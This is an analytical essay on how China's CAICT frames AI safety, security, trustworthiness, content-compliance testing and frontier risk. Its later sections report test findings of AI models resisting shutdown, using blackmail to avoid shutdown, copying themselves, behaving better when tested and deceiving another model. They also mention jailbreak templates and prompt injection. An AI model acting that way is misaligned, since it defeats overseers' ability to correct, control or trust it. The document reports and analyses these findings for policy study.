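# What CAICT means by AI safety: security, trustworthiness, content rules and frontier risk

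## CAICT and its two basic words: 安全 (safety or security) and 可信 (trustworthy)

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a research institute under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which oversees the country's telecoms, electronics and software industries. CAICT publishes white papers on technology policy, tests AI products, and drafts standards and voluntary commitments for companies. Its writing on the dangers of AI repeatedly uses two Chinese words, 安全 (*anquan*), which means both safety and security, and 可信 (*kexin*), which means trustworthy. CAICT has used both loosely, and between 2018 and 2026 it did not always use the same word for the same problem.

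### A tester without a veto

CAICT advises and runs tests, but it does not issue licences. In *Beijing's Approach to Trustworthy AI Isn't So Dissimilar from the World's* (MacroPolo, 2021), Matt Sheehan described it as an influential think tank that is subordinate to the ministry and often represents the ministry's position. In its October 2024 survey *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy looked for Chinese bodies that do similar work to the American and British AI safety institutes (AISIs) and identified CAICT as a promising partner on evaluations. CAICT had been running third-party AI evaluations since 2018. It also manages the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), a group of companies and academic institutions, and this probably gives it much of its influence over the industry. Companies have a commercial reason to take the tests because they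 can show customers a good score.

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main online censorship office, also regulates AI, and companies must pass its review before they can offer a generative AI product to the public. A bad result in a CAICT test doesn't block a launch, but it does lose the company a selling point. Technical standards come largely from a third body, TC260, a cybersecurity committee within the national standards organisation. It has written a voluntary framework for managing AI risk and a standard for testing what generative models produce.

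### One word for accident and attack

English speakers usually distinguish safety, which is protection against unintended harm, from security, which is protection against deliberate harm. 安全 means being out of danger, whatever the source, so it can refer both to whether a car's brakes work and to whether its lock keeps out thieves.

Translators therefore have to choose between "safety" and "security" or use both. Jeffrey Ding used both in the title of *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, an issue of ChinAI, his newsletter on Chinese AI writing. CAICT faced the same ambiguity in the report Ding was translating, *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), when it had to tell Chinese readers that the UK's AI Safety Institute had become the AI Security Institute. The Chinese name, 人工智能安全研究所, fits both versions, so CAICT printed the English names to show the change.

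There is also a political sense. Sheehan, cited in *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, found that the Communist Party's phrase about keeping AI "safe/secure, reliable and controllable" has historically referred mainly to national security and sovereign control over the technology, and secondarily to the technical safety of the systems. Several CAICT documents open with this phrase, and readers cannot assume that it refers to malfunctioning models.

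### What the 2018 white paper borrowed

CAICT first set out what 安全 means for AI in its AI Security White Paper of September 2018. DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) of excerpts from it uses "security" throughout, and for this document the choice is mostly right. The project team gave AI security three parts:

- reducing the risks that come from immature AI technology and from its malicious use;
- promoting the use of AI in cybersecurity and public safety;
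- building a management system to keep AI development secure and steady.

The first item covers both accidents and attacks. The second is stranger to a Western reader because it treats AI as a tool for security as well as a source of danger. CAICT's examples include intrusion detection and financial risk control, but also reviewing online expression for harmful content and monitoring public opinion.

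CAICT divided the risks to cyberspace into four categories: cybersecurity, data security, information security and algorithmic security. The first three were existing fields into which CAICT fitted AI. Cybersecurity covered vulnerabilities and backdoors in machine-learning frameworks. Data security covered biased training data, tampering and leaks of private data, although bias can arise without an attacker. Information security covered harmful content spread with the help of AI. Only algorithmic security, which covered black-box decisions and defects in the model, was specific to AI. Above these four categories, CAICT placed societal security, which covered structural unemployment and physical injury, and national security, which covered military uses and threats to the political system.

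CAICT's 2018 paper also borrowed its remedies from cybersecurity. It recommended attack-and-defence drills, early-warning systems, emergency response, third-party assessment, and cooperation between AI companies and the cybersecurity firms that held databases of vulnerabilities and incidents. CAICT's 2019 white paper on AI data security, *人工智能数据安全白皮书*, started from the 2018 paper's account of AI security.

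This inheritance from network security helped because it provided working methods when AI safety had few. But a vulnerability database works best for flaws that somebody can locate and patch, and it works much less well for a biased training set and not at all for a problem like unemployment.

### Trustworthiness and its five properties

The second word, 可信 (trustworthy), has different origins. In July 2021, CAICT and JD Explore Academy, the research lab of the e-commerce company JD, published the *White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. Its preface cites the G20's AI principles and the place of user trust in European and American policy. MacroPolo's Sheehan noticed that the paper's five properties of trustworthy AI match a framework from the consulting firm Deloitte almost exactly and are also close to the OECD's definition.

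CAICT still used the same five as guiding principles three years later, in CAICT's *人工智能风险治理报告* (2024), its report on AI risk governance. The two papers together, with one example from 2026, give a remedy for each property:

- Reliable and controllable. The system should do what its makers intend, and people should be able to control it. In 2024 CAICT proposed adversarial training and simulated attacks, to find out whether a model stays stable when somebody disturbs its input.
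- Transparent and explainable. Here CAICT proposed visualisation tools and algorithms that help people analyse how a model reaches a decision.
- Protective of privacy. The 2021 authors recommended federated learning, which trains a shared model while the data stay with their holders, and differential privacy, which adds calculated noise so that nobody can pick out one person's record.
- Clear about responsibility. No algorithm supplies this. The 2021 authors wanted more legislation and commercial AI insurance, and in 2024 CAICT divided duties between the company that provides the technology and the company that builds a product on it.
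- Diverse and inclusive, which in practice mostly means fair. CAICT's 2024 proposals include tools that detect skewed data. By January 2026 CAICT could also report that financial firms were adjusting the weights of model features to even out how they assess different groups.

In use, 可信 came to cover much more than this list. Wang Yuntao presented CAICT's framework to an international audience two years later. *Trustworthy AI framework and best practices* (Wang, 2023) lists as "trust issues" Tesla crashes, a pair of glasses that unlocked 19 phones by fooling their face recognition, deepfakes, leaks of personal data, and the user's right to know how an algorithm decides. The crashes are safety problems in the English sense and the glasses are a security problem, so 可信 is no narrower than 安全.

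In the 2021 scheme, safety seems to be a part of trustworthiness. None of the five properties has 安全 in its name, but when CAICT summarised the 2021 paper in 2024, it listed five problems: algorithm safety/security, opacity, discrimination in data, unclear liability and privacy leaks. The last four are plainly the opposites of four of the properties, which leaves algorithm safety/security and the property "reliable and controllable" unmatched. Elsewhere in the 2024 report, CAICT told companies to build their culture on safety/security, transparency, fairness, accountability and privacy protection, which is the same list of properties with 安全 in place of reliability.

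But CAICT also treats trustworthiness as part of 安全. The 2024 report, according to its subtitle, offers a practical plan for 安全治理 (safety/security governance), and it uses the five properties of trustworthiness as the plan's principles. Here 安全 covers the whole project, including privacy and fairness. CAICT therefore uses 安全 in both a narrow sense, roughly robustness, and a wide one, roughly the absence of any serious harm, and it doesn't say when it switches between them.

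### Endogenous and derived safety

In the 2024 report, CAICT divided this wide sense of AI safety/security into two parts. One is endogenous safety (内生安全), which concerns faults in the AI system's own data, algorithms, models, software and infrastructure. The examples are poisoned or badly labelled training data, sensitive information left in that data, decisions nobody can explain, prompt injection (instructions an attacker slips into a model's input), theft of a model's parameters, and security holes in open-source AI software.

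Derived safety (衍生安全) concerns harms that arise when people use the system, and CAICT sorted these by who suffers. For individuals and organisations, it named leaks of personal data and trade secrets through careless input, intellectual property infringement, and crime, such as a deepfake fraud in Hong Kong in February 2024 that took HK$200 million. For the state and society, it named job losses and false information that disturbs public opinion and political security. On jobs, it cited the International Monetary Fund's estimate that AI will affect 40% of jobs in emerging markets and 26% in low-income countries. For humanity as a whole, it named the energy use and carbon emissions from training models, and the misuse of AI for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

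CAICT then connected this to the word "risk" in the paper's title. Safety problems may lead to risks. A system that makes wrong decisions creates operational risk, and problems such as discrimination may create larger risks as AI spreads.

The division sorts problems by where they arise, regardless of intent. Endogenous problems include both attacks, such as prompt injection, and accidents, such as bad labelling. Derived problems include deepfake fraud, which is deliberate, and unemployment, which is not. This is a sensible way to organise the problems covered by a word like 安全, because a company can use it to decide whether the engineers who build the model should act, or the people who deploy it and watch how customers use it.

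The line between endogenous and derived problems is not very firm, though. In 2024 CAICT classed security holes in open-source tools such as LocalAI, which lets users run models on their own machines, as endogenous. In January 2026 it classed a similar weakness in Ollama, another tool for running models locally, as a derived problem arising from the open-source supply chain. By default, Ollama left a network port open without checking who was connecting. The levels of harm were now individuals, groups and society, and no longer included humanity. CAICT discussed the dangers of more autonomous AI, from models that resist shutdown or deceive their testers to superintelligence, among the endogenous problems, and returned to the long-term dangers in its closing outlook.

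### Where hallucination belongs

Hallucination, the production of fluent but false or unfounded output, is a good test of these categories because it is common and usually happens without anyone intending harm. CAICT reported in January 2026 that its AI institute had found hallucination rates above 10% in large language models and above 30% in multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text. ChinAI's Ding adds that the evaluation is part of CAICT's AI Safety Benchmark, and that all fifteen models in the published results exceeded 10%, though their rates varied widely.

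The figures are hard to apply to ordinary use. CAICT reported the two thresholds without the test questions, and a model that fails one question in ten on a difficult test may fail far fewer in daily conversation. The models also date from 2025 at the latest. Two rates from a single report cannot show CAICT's claim that gains in creative tasks such as mathematics and coding often come with a loss of factual accuracy.

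CAICT distinguishes two kinds of hallucination and describes how to test for each. A factual hallucination conflicts with real-world facts, so testers compare the answer with authoritative sources they retrieve or with a bank of standard questions and answers. A faithfulness hallucination conflicts with what the user supplied, so testers look for contradictions with the input and the earlier conversation, and score whether the model understood the request.

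Neither test involves an attacker, so hallucination is usually not a security failure. It can become one if somebody has planted false knowledge or malicious backdoors in the training data, which CAICT warns can pass into a model's output. Not every hallucination is a safety failure either. An invented date in a school essay endangers nobody, but CAICT warns in its chapter on medicine that wrong advice from a model may directly affect a patient's life. Trustworthiness fits best, because a model that makes things up is unreliable whether or not anyone gets hurt, and reliability comes first in the 2021 list.

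CAICT nonetheless classifies hallucination under endogenous safety, as a control problem that grows with the model's abilities. It places the cause inside the model because language models generate text from statistical patterns, without real understanding in its view, which makes hallucination hard to eliminate. But this classification obscures how the model is used, which matters most for harm. CAICT's own medical examples rely on measures around the model, such as retrieving passages from a checked knowledge base before it answers and placing guardrails in front of it. These measures can make a hospital assistant much safer even if the underlying model hallucinates as often as before.

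### From "security" to "safety/security governance"

The titles use "security" in 2018, "trustworthy" in 2021, "risk governance" in December 2024 and "safety/security governance" in January 2026, but these differences don't necessarily show that CAICT changed its mind. Some are only a matter of translation, because the first and last titles both contain 安全. Others may reflect which part of CAICT wrote the paper. The bibliography of *人工智能安全(精装版)*, a Chinese book on AI security, credits the 2018 paper to CAICT's security research institute, while the 2024 report carries the name of its AI institute. The terms also overlapped. In April 2022, CAICT's *Artificial Intelligence White Paper* (2022) combined the two words as 可信安全, "trustworthiness and safety", and the phrase in the 2026 title had already appeared in the subtitle of the 2024 report.

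CAICT's list of dangers has stayed fairly stable. Tampered training data, black-box algorithms, leaked personal data, lost jobs and manipulated public opinion appear in both 2018 and 2024. By 2026 CAICT had added hallucination, emotional dependence on chatbots, flaws in AI agents and models that resist shutdown. The use of AI as a security tool, one of the three parts of the 2018 definition, had been reduced to examples from particular industries, such as telecoms companies that use language models to defend their networks. In 2018 CAICT wrote largely about what the state should do, from privacy law to home-grown chips and algorithms, whereas the 2026 framework gives companies management and technical measures for developing, deploying and using AI.

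The larger change is in how CAICT sees network security, from which it took most of its first categories. In the 2026 preface, it lists how AI safety differs from network and data security: the sources of risk are more varied, the defences are still experimental, testing is harder, and established management methods do not fit. It also concedes that its analysis is based on current technology and known risks, and calls for an understanding of 安全 that changes as AI does.

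## Content security: official values, legal duties and what CAICT tests

Content security (内容安全) means keeping a model's outputs within what Chinese law and official values permit. When CAICT began testing language models in 2024, most of its questions tested content security. The concept overlaps with harmlessness, Western developers' usual term for a model not helping people hurt themselves or others. Terrorist propaganda and incitement to ethnic hatred violate both standards.

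An answer that hurts nobody may still fail on content security if it offends the state. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) describes a set of sample test questions, created partly by a body that helped draft China's national standard on generative AI. Some check whether a model identifies advocating human rights as a possible threat to state power. An essay in favour of human rights may therefore be a content security failure even though it is harmless in the ordinary sense.

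By comparison, the AILuminate test from MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, has hazard categories that include violent crimes, suicide and self-harm, sexual content, and specialised advice. In MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, software evaluators check each response against a written list of these hazards. None of the categories protects a government's image, and testers could apply them in most countries with small changes.

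### What the law requires

The legal duties come mainly from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect in August 2023. The measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and require providers to uphold "socialist core values". Officially these are twelve values, including patriotism, harmony and the rule of law, but for an AI company they are mostly a list of prohibitions.

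CAICT describes China's system as a chain of algorithm filing, security assessment and enforcement campaigns. According to its 2024 report, providers must file with the authorities, carry out a security assessment and go through ethics review for products that may strongly affect public opinion or that touch on human health or public safety. By November 2024, 252 generative AI products had completed filing and another 57 had completed registration.

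The Measures do not tell an engineer how many bad answers are too many. For that, companies turn to a national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect in November 2025. It is formally a recommended standard, but its drafters wrote it to support filing and registration, so a company that wants to launch a chatbot has good reason to follow it. They listed 31 risks in five groups:

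- Violations of socialist core values (eight risks). These include inciting subversion of state power, harming the national image, undermining national unity, promoting terrorism, and spreading pornography or false and harmful information.
- Discrimination (nine risks), for example by ethnicity, belief, region, gender, age or health.
- Commercial violations (five), such as infringing intellectual property or disclosing trade secrets.
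- Violations of other people's rights (seven), including their health, reputation and privacy.
- Inaccurate or useless content (two), which counts for services with higher safety requirements, such as medical or financial information.

Most of these items would look familiar in an American company's usage policy. Nearly all the unfamiliar ones are in the first group. The drafters required the most thorough testing for the first two groups.

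### Passing and failing the national standard

A provider has to build three question banks and update them at least once a month. The main one has at least 2,000 questions designed to draw out risky content, with at least 50 for each risk in the first two groups and 20 for each of the others. The second has at least 500 questions that the model should refuse. The third has at least 500 that it should *not* refuse, on subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnic groups and heroic martyrs. The drafters evidently expected companies to refuse anything that mentioned politics as a precaution.

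Take an imaginary chatbot whose assessors draw the minimum number of questions for each check:

| Check | Questions | Pass mark | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers free of all 31 risks, judged by people | 1,000 | at least 90% | 930 (93%) | Pass |
| The same, judged by keywords or a classifier | 1,000 | at least 90% | 915 (91.5%) | Pass |
| Refuses what it should refuse | 300 | at least 95% | 288 (96%) | Pass |
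| Refuses what it should answer | 300 | at most 5% | 21 (7%) | Fail |

The chatbot fails because it must meet every requirement and it refuses too many questions. It passes if its developers loosen the filters until it refuses no more than 15 of the last 300 questions, provided the other three scores still meet their requirements.

These pass marks are averages, with no minimum for any single risk. Suppose the main bank has exactly 2,000 questions, 50 of them on separatism. A random draw of 1,000 will contain about 25 of those, and a model that got all 25 wrong and everything else right would score 97.5%. In the refusal test, about 12 of the 300 questions would cover separatism, and a model that answered all 12 but refused the rest would still have refused 96%. A rude generalisation about an age group and a call to violence each count as one bad answer, so a score of 93% is a poor measure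 of how dangerous the other 7% is. A provider would still be unwise to rely on the lack of minimums, since the regulator also reviews the service.

The standard also bars providers from training on a source if more than 5% of the sampled material is "illegal and unhealthy", and requires them to filter all data before training. In a manual check of at least 4,000 items, 96% must be clean.

### How CAICT's benchmark works

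Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security are among the organisations credited with drafting this standard, but CAICT is not. CAICT launched its own AI Safety Benchmark through the AIIA in April 2024. This is a separate test that companies take voluntarily.

CAICT and more than 30 partner organisations start from a large collection of test questions in three dimensions. "Bottom lines and red lines" (底线红线) covers outputs a model must never produce, data security covers leaks of information, and social ethics covers problems such as bias. In December 2024 CAICT reported over 500,000 test inputs and filed all three dimensions, including data security, under content security. By January 2026 it reported over a million items and more than 30 types of risk. Both totals far exceed the 2,000 questions a provider needs under the national standard, though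 a million items spread over some 30 risks may include many near-copies.

The testers then disguise the questions. In 2024 CAICT had more than 80 templates for prompt attacks, along with dozens of attacks that combine images and text. A template is reusable text, such as a role-play scenario, into which the tester inserts a forbidden question. The 2026 report cites more than 20 attack methods, including adversarial attacks, leading prompts and prompt injection. The national standard requires providers to monitor for malicious input, but its pass marks do not depend on disguised questions, so CAICT's test adds most to the standard by using them.

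Finally, the testers put the questions to the model and judge its answers. CAICT calls the results quantifiable, but neither report gives a scoring formula or a pass mark. The published findings are mostly rates (such as the share of answers with harmful content) or broad levels of risk (as in the 2025 evaluation of coding models). Outsiders can therefore tell that one model did worse than another, but not what result CAICT would consider good enough.

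Some of the early questions went well beyond legal compliance. ChinAI's *Abandoned?* mentions first-round items called "Appeal for power" and "Inclination for anti-humanity". IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, a summary of the 2024 survey by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, instead lists "appeals for rights", along with gender bias, violent content and "public order and morality". The Chinese words for power (权力) and rights (权利) sound identical, which may explain the discrepancy. The distinction matters because a chatbot that asks for legal rights is much less worrying than one that seeks control.

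On either reading, these items probably show less than their names suggest. A chat model can learn to deny wanting power the same way it learns to avoid slurs. To find out whether it would actually seek power, testers would have to give it tools and a goal and watch what it did.

### From three dimensions to five

CAICT has kept the benchmark going, unlike some of its Chinese rivals. In the last quarter of 2024, it tested nine multimodal models and seven language models against various attacks. The update for the first quarter of 2025 covered only hallucination, and Ding concluded that the benchmark was shrinking. He withdrew that conclusion in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* after finding a coding evaluation he had missed.

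Version 2.0, from 2025, has five dimensions: content, protection, application, scenario and frontier. Content security covered all three of the original dimensions and is now one of five. CAICT says little about what the other four contain. Protection presumably concerns resistance to attack, while application and scenario suggest tests of finished products and particular industries. The frontier dimension gives the most severe risks their own category.

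The 2026 evaluations use another set of five categories, which ChinAI translates as internal, platform, application, AI-empowered and infrastructure safety/security. They include a test for AI smartphones and another for platforms on which developers build models. CAICT is testing more kinds of product than it did in 2024, but it is harder to tell from the list whether it is testing for more severe dangers.

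### Sensitive reasoning and harmful answers

CAICT's November 2025 safety report includes two findings about reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Both are known in English through ChinAI. In the first, CAICT and Ant Group, a financial technology company affiliated with Alibaba, tested the full 671-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1. They found that 6% of its reasoning processes involved sensitive categories and called this a "new type of content security risk".

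Ding's summary doesn't include the number of prompts, a list of the categories, or how often the final answer was also a problem, so the 6% could describe different things. R1's reasoning might have contained dangerous instructions even though its final answer was a refusal. That would be a leak, because DeepSeek's chatbot shows users the reasoning. Or the reasoning might only have identified a question as being about separatism and concluded that R1 should refuse. That would touch a sensitive category, but it is what R1's developers wanted.

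To judge harmlessness, a tester would need to know which of these happened and whether a reader could do anything with the text, but these questions may not matter for content security. The national standard defines model-generated content as the model's direct output before any further processing, which, read literally, includes the reasoning. The finding suggests that CAICT is also willing to count a sensitive passage as a risk wherever it appears, even if the user never acts on it or reads only the answer.

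Training a model to keep forbidden subjects out of its written reasoning could also make deception harder to catch. In January 2026 CAICT itself recommended monitoring a model's chain of thought together with its output to detect deception. A model trained this way may reason much as before but write less of it down, leaving less for the monitor to check. It would be safer to hide the forbidden passages from users and keep the reasoning intact for the people checking the model.

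The second finding concerns the answers of a Chinese reasoning model released in 2025, which CAICT did not name. Under inducement attacks, its rate of harmful content rose by 200%, meaning it tripled, but Ding's account doesn't include the starting rate. A rise from 1% to 3% would leave the model well within the national standard's 90% mark, but a rise from 5% to 15% would not. Even so, this result is easier to interpret than the R1 figure because it concerns a safeguard that fails under attack. That weakness would matter whether the attacker wanted a banned slogan or help with a cyberattack.

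### Compliance tests and frontier tests

CAICT's November 2025 report found that Chinese and foreign benchmarks use similar methods but cover different subjects, according to AI Safety in China, the newsletter of the Beijing-based organisation Concordia AI. Foreign testers emphasise frontier risks and malicious intent, while Chinese testers look more at compliance with domestic law, policy and values. CAICT divides the field the same way in its January 2026 report, which lists its own benchmark under content security and the work of the American evaluator METR under dangerous capability thresholds.

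This is broadly right but oversimplified. MLCommons also tests content, and some Chinese researchers test for frontier risk. *CRiskEval* (Shi and Xiong, 2025) presents a Chinese dataset, built at Tianjin University, that measures models' inclinations towards behaviours such as acquiring resources and coordinating maliciously.

There is a decent case that compliance testing also helps prepare companies for other dangers. To pass, a company needs fresh question banks, classifiers, people who can judge answers, and a model that can tell a forbidden request from an ordinary one on the same subject. A team that knows how to stop disguised requests for banned political material can use many of the same tools and methods against disguised requests for malware.

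*Chinese SafetyQA* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) offers some indirect support. Researchers from Alibaba, CAICT and Nanjing University wrote 2,000 short questions on subjects such as Chinese law, discrimination and ethics, leaving out political and ideological ones. In a further test of seven models, the more knowledgeable ones usually also responded more safely to risky Chinese prompts. But OpenAI's o1-preview, which was presumably not built to comply with Chinese rules, scored highest on the questions, with 73 out of 100, and larger models beat smaller ones from the same family. General ability may therefore explain both the knowledge and the safer answers.

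Good behaviour on content does not automatically carry over to other risks. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025), where 1 is the best score, Alibaba's Qwen3 got 0.81 for content safety, ahead of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.73, but only 0.61 for system and operational risks, which include cyberattacks. DeepSeek R1 got 0.54 for content and 0.28 for system and operational risks, and Z.ai's GLM-4.5-Air got 0.62 and 0.29. Chinese content rules cannot fully explain these gaps, because Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and xAI's Grok 4 also scored more than 0.20 lower on system and operational risks than on content. The benchmark's content category also covers subjects such as violence and hate, not Chinese political limits.

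Content-testing skills probably transfer best to testing for misuse by people who type in bad requests. They transfer poorly to measuring what a model is capable of, because a content test ends when the model refuses, whereas measuring whether a model could help build a weapon requires getting past the refusal. A bank of questions also won't reveal much about a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test.

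The argument that compliance crowds out work on other risks rests more on incentives than on direct evidence, but the incentives are strong. Under the national standard, a provider must maintain at least 10,000 filter keywords, update them every week and renew its question banks every month, and it needs a good test result to launch. The standard's list of 31 risks does not mention biological weapons or models that evade their operators, so a company with a small safety team will reasonably do the content work first and may never get to those risks.

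## Frontier and loss-of-control risk in CAICT's documents since 2023

CAICT said little about highly advanced AI in its early papers. Even the national security risks in its 2018 white paper depended on how people used the technology. In 2021, CAICT and JD Explore Academy advised caution about research on general AI, meaning systems that could do most kinds of intellectual work. The advice was sensible, but their five properties of trustworthy AI gave a laboratory no obvious way to follow it. The properties suit an existing product, such as a credit-scoring model, better than a research programme with unpredictable results.

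Frontier risk is severe risk from the most capable models, through misuse or the model's own behaviour. CAICT reported others' concerns about it in 2024 and made it a separate category in November 2025.

### Two meanings of 失控

The Chinese word for loss of control, 失控 (*shikong*), makes this change hard to trace. In *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), written for CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University, the legal scholar Li Qiang found no established definition of the word for AI in Chinese writing.

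Li separates two meanings of loss of control. Either a system stops working according to its rules or its operators' wishes, or people lose the power to direct or manage it. A warehouse robot that drives into a shelf because of a broken sensor is out of control in the first sense, but a worker can still press the emergency stop. A model that copies itself to another server before its operators can delete it is out of control in the second sense, even if its software works perfectly. Li's definition joins the two meanings with "or", so it covers both cases.

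CISS also records a looser use of "loss of control" in China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which warns of losing control over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. The danger in this case is that terrorists could obtain that knowledge.

CAICT's December 2024 report uses 失控 in both of its main senses. The word means malfunction where the report lists it beside wrong decisions as a fault in a running system that creates operational risk. It probably means malfunction again where the report cites a Brookings Institution warning that when a company adapts another developer's model, neither of them understands the whole system, so the adaptation may add software errors and 失控. But in the report's summary of the Bletchley Declaration, which governments issued at the first AI safety summit in November 2023, the word means humans losing control of frontier models,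 with possibly catastrophic results.

The meaning of "loss of control" is still unsettled in CAICT's 2026 texts. In its January governance report, CAICT listed "technical loss of control" alongside failures of value alignment among problems that fixed defences cannot handle, which seems closer to the second sense. In an industry report from the same month, CAICT called for a safety baseline in the physical world and for preventing "loss-of-control behaviour", which could mean a robot malfunctioning or a robot defying its operators. The frequency of the term is therefore a poor measure of how seriously CAICT takes the second danger.

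### What CAICT reported in 2024

In the December 2024 report, frontier risk appears mostly in accounts of what others had said. CAICT described a growing international concern with "forward-looking" risks and gave these examples:

- The UK's AI Safety Institute treated the autonomy and the misuse of frontier models as core categories of risk.
- At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to set risk thresholds and to pause development or deployment if the risk became too great.
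- The OECD identified 38 possible future risks from AI and picked out ten for more attention from policymakers.

CAICT also cited an article in *Science* in which 25 experts warned about extreme risks from rapid progress in AI. It didn't object to any of this, but it built little of it into its own scheme. It placed weapons misuse among the derived harms, those that arise from how people use AI, and cited OpenAI's admission that its o1 model had significantly increased the risk of misuse. Its category of endogenous faults, those inside the system, had no entry for a model that evades its operators.

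As a result, a company that followed the 2024 framework would have no particular reason to check whether a model behaved differently when there was no sign that it was being monitored. However, the company commitments that CAICT published in the same month included a pledge on frontier safety research, so CAICT had taken up frontier safety in its work with industry before adding it to its classification of risks.

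### Alignment resistance and self-awareness

That changed on 24 November 2025 with a 58-page report. According to AI Safety in China, CAICT singled out model-level "frontier risks" and divided them into two kinds, "alignment resistance" and the development of self-awareness. "Alignment resistance" presumably means that a model resists or undoes training meant to align it with human intentions.

Alignment resistance is a more useful category than self-awareness because it is much easier to test. A tester can train a model to behave differently, then check whether the old behaviour returns. Self-awareness may not matter to the risk, since a system could evade shutdown without being aware of anything. CAICT's example of self-awareness was a case of AI agents talking to each other in a non-human language. That could make the agents harder to supervise, but two programs can switch to a more efficient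 code without being self-aware.

Like CAICT's document, Framework 2.0 ties loss of control to AI becoming self-aware, after which, in the passage CISS quotes, it might seek power and compete with humans for control. Both documents would be easier to act on if they described the behaviour without referring to consciousness.

### Shutdown refusal, blackmail and self-copying

CAICT came closer to this in January 2026. The industry report discussed "real" risks, such as hallucination and attacks on agents, alongside frontier risks. It now described frontier risks by citing tests in which models had copied themselves, refused shutdown, and deceived or coerced people. The governance report covered the last two and added evasion of testing.

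The best-known results concern American models. Palisade Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, found that OpenAI's o3 avoided being shut down in 7 of 100 runs, even after an explicit instruction to allow it. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 84% of runs to stop testers shutting it down. CAICT wrote that OpenAI's models got around the shutdown script in "a large number" of tests, but the rate it then cites is 7%. Both rates come from artificial scenarios, so they show that the behaviour can occur but not how often it would occur in ordinary use.

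Chinese models also appear, but less prominently. CAICT named Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B and a Llama model from Meta as able to copy themselves, and reported that a team at Fudan University had found this ability in 11 of 32 Chinese and foreign models. The governance report cites research in which models with 32 to 671 billion parameters behaved more safely when they were being tested. It doesn't name the models, but DeepSeek R1 has 671 billion parameters. A slide version that ChinAI translated also mentions a chess game from February 2025 in which DeepSeek persuaded ChatGPT that the rules had changed, made illegal moves and won. The game is weak evidence of deception, because chatbots often lose track of a chessboard without intending to deceive.

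CAICT recommended testing for such behaviour with methods from foreign laboratories. One is to confuse a model about whether it is in training, under evaluation or in real use, so that it can't behave well only when tested. Another is a honeypot, a task that looks routine but gives the model a chance to reveal abilities it has been hiding. CAICT described both as proposals from industry and academia and gave no results of its own.

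In apparent contrast, CAICT opens the same report by saying that global attention had moved from macro-level risks to the safety risks of industrial development, with more emphasis on releasing the value of the technology. Its evidence includes France renaming the "safety summit" an "action summit" and the British institute replacing "safety" with "security" in its name.

The summit is a fair example, but the institute is a doubtful one, since "security" covers many severe dangers. Governments did become more interested in adoption, but CAICT's own survey in the next chapter suggests that concern about severe risks continued. In July 2025 a group of scientists including Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao called for red lines on AI behaviour. By September, 20 developers had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and in December New York's governor signed a law that sets limits for the most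 advanced models.

In the closing outlook, CAICT's short- and medium-term concerns are labels for AI content, explainable decisions, company management systems and tests for particular industries. It then turns to the distant future, when AI may exceed human intelligence or even become self-aware, and when it is very uncertain whether AI's behaviour will agree with humanity's core interests. It recommends addressing this through international cooperation and research on "safety by design" in theory, algorithms and system architecture. The order suggests that CAICT takes the long-term problem seriously but expects others to have time to solve it.

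### Why loss of control ranks medium-low

According to AI Safety in China, the November 2025 report bases that order on severity of harm, likelihood and technological maturity, which seems to mean how far the technology behind the risk has developed. Severe and likely risks that already appear in current systems get high priority. Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries get medium priority, because they are likely and the technology is mature but the harm is fairly limited. Self-awareness and loss of control in artificial general intelligence (AGI) get "medium-low" priority because, although the harm would be very severe, CAICT considers them unlikely in the near term and the technology immature.

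Whether this follows depends on how a company combines the three variables. The numbers below, and the formula that multiplies them, are invented.

| Calculation | Chatbot data leak | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Severity × likelihood, open-ended scale | 3 × 90% = 2.7 | 1,000 × 0.5% = 5 |
| Severity × likelihood, scale from 1 to 5 | 3 × 90% = 2.7 | 5 × 0.5% = 0.025 |
| Open-ended scale, then × maturity | 2.7 × 0.9 = 2.43 | 5 × 0.2 = 1 |

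Loss of control ranks first when severity is scored on an open-ended scale, but it almost drops out of the ranking on a five-point scale, even with the same probability estimates. A five-point scale cannot represent a harm hundreds of times worse than a data leak, so a company that chooses one has determined the ranking before it estimates any probabilities.

The last line reverses the first by adding maturity, which may count the technology's immaturity twice. For example, a 20% chance that the dangerous technology will exist in the period and a 2.5% chance of losing control of it if it does give a combined risk of 0.5%. That figure already accounts for immaturity, so multiplying by 0.2 again would lower it to 0.1%, a fifth of the actual risk.

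Maturity can also be read, more charitably, as a measure of how much anyone can usefully do today. A company can fix a chatbot that leaks data this week, while money spent guarding against a system nobody has built may be wasted. Planning this way is reasonable for a product team. It suits a national research institute less well, because the lack of a known remedy is a reason to start research early.

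Likelihood is also an unreliable basis for the ranking. In January 2026 CAICT conceded that companies find it hard to calculate the probability of events such as the use of AI for biological or chemical weapons. The probability of losing control of an AGI can hardly be easier to calculate. The rule also doesn't seem to cover models that resist shutdown, which CAICT described two months later. Such models exist, so the technology isn't wholly immature, but the harm so far has been confined to tests. It's unclear whether they belong with AGI near the bottom of the list or with current problems at the top.

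CAICT's earlier rule might have led to a different result. In December 2024 CAICT told companies to compare a risk's severity with how much of it people would accept, and to give the risk high priority if its severity was far greater. Few people would accept much risk of permanently losing control of AI. A company could still have given that risk a lower priority because it seemed unlikely, since CAICT also asked companies to estimate likelihood, but immaturity wasn't a separate reason to lower it.

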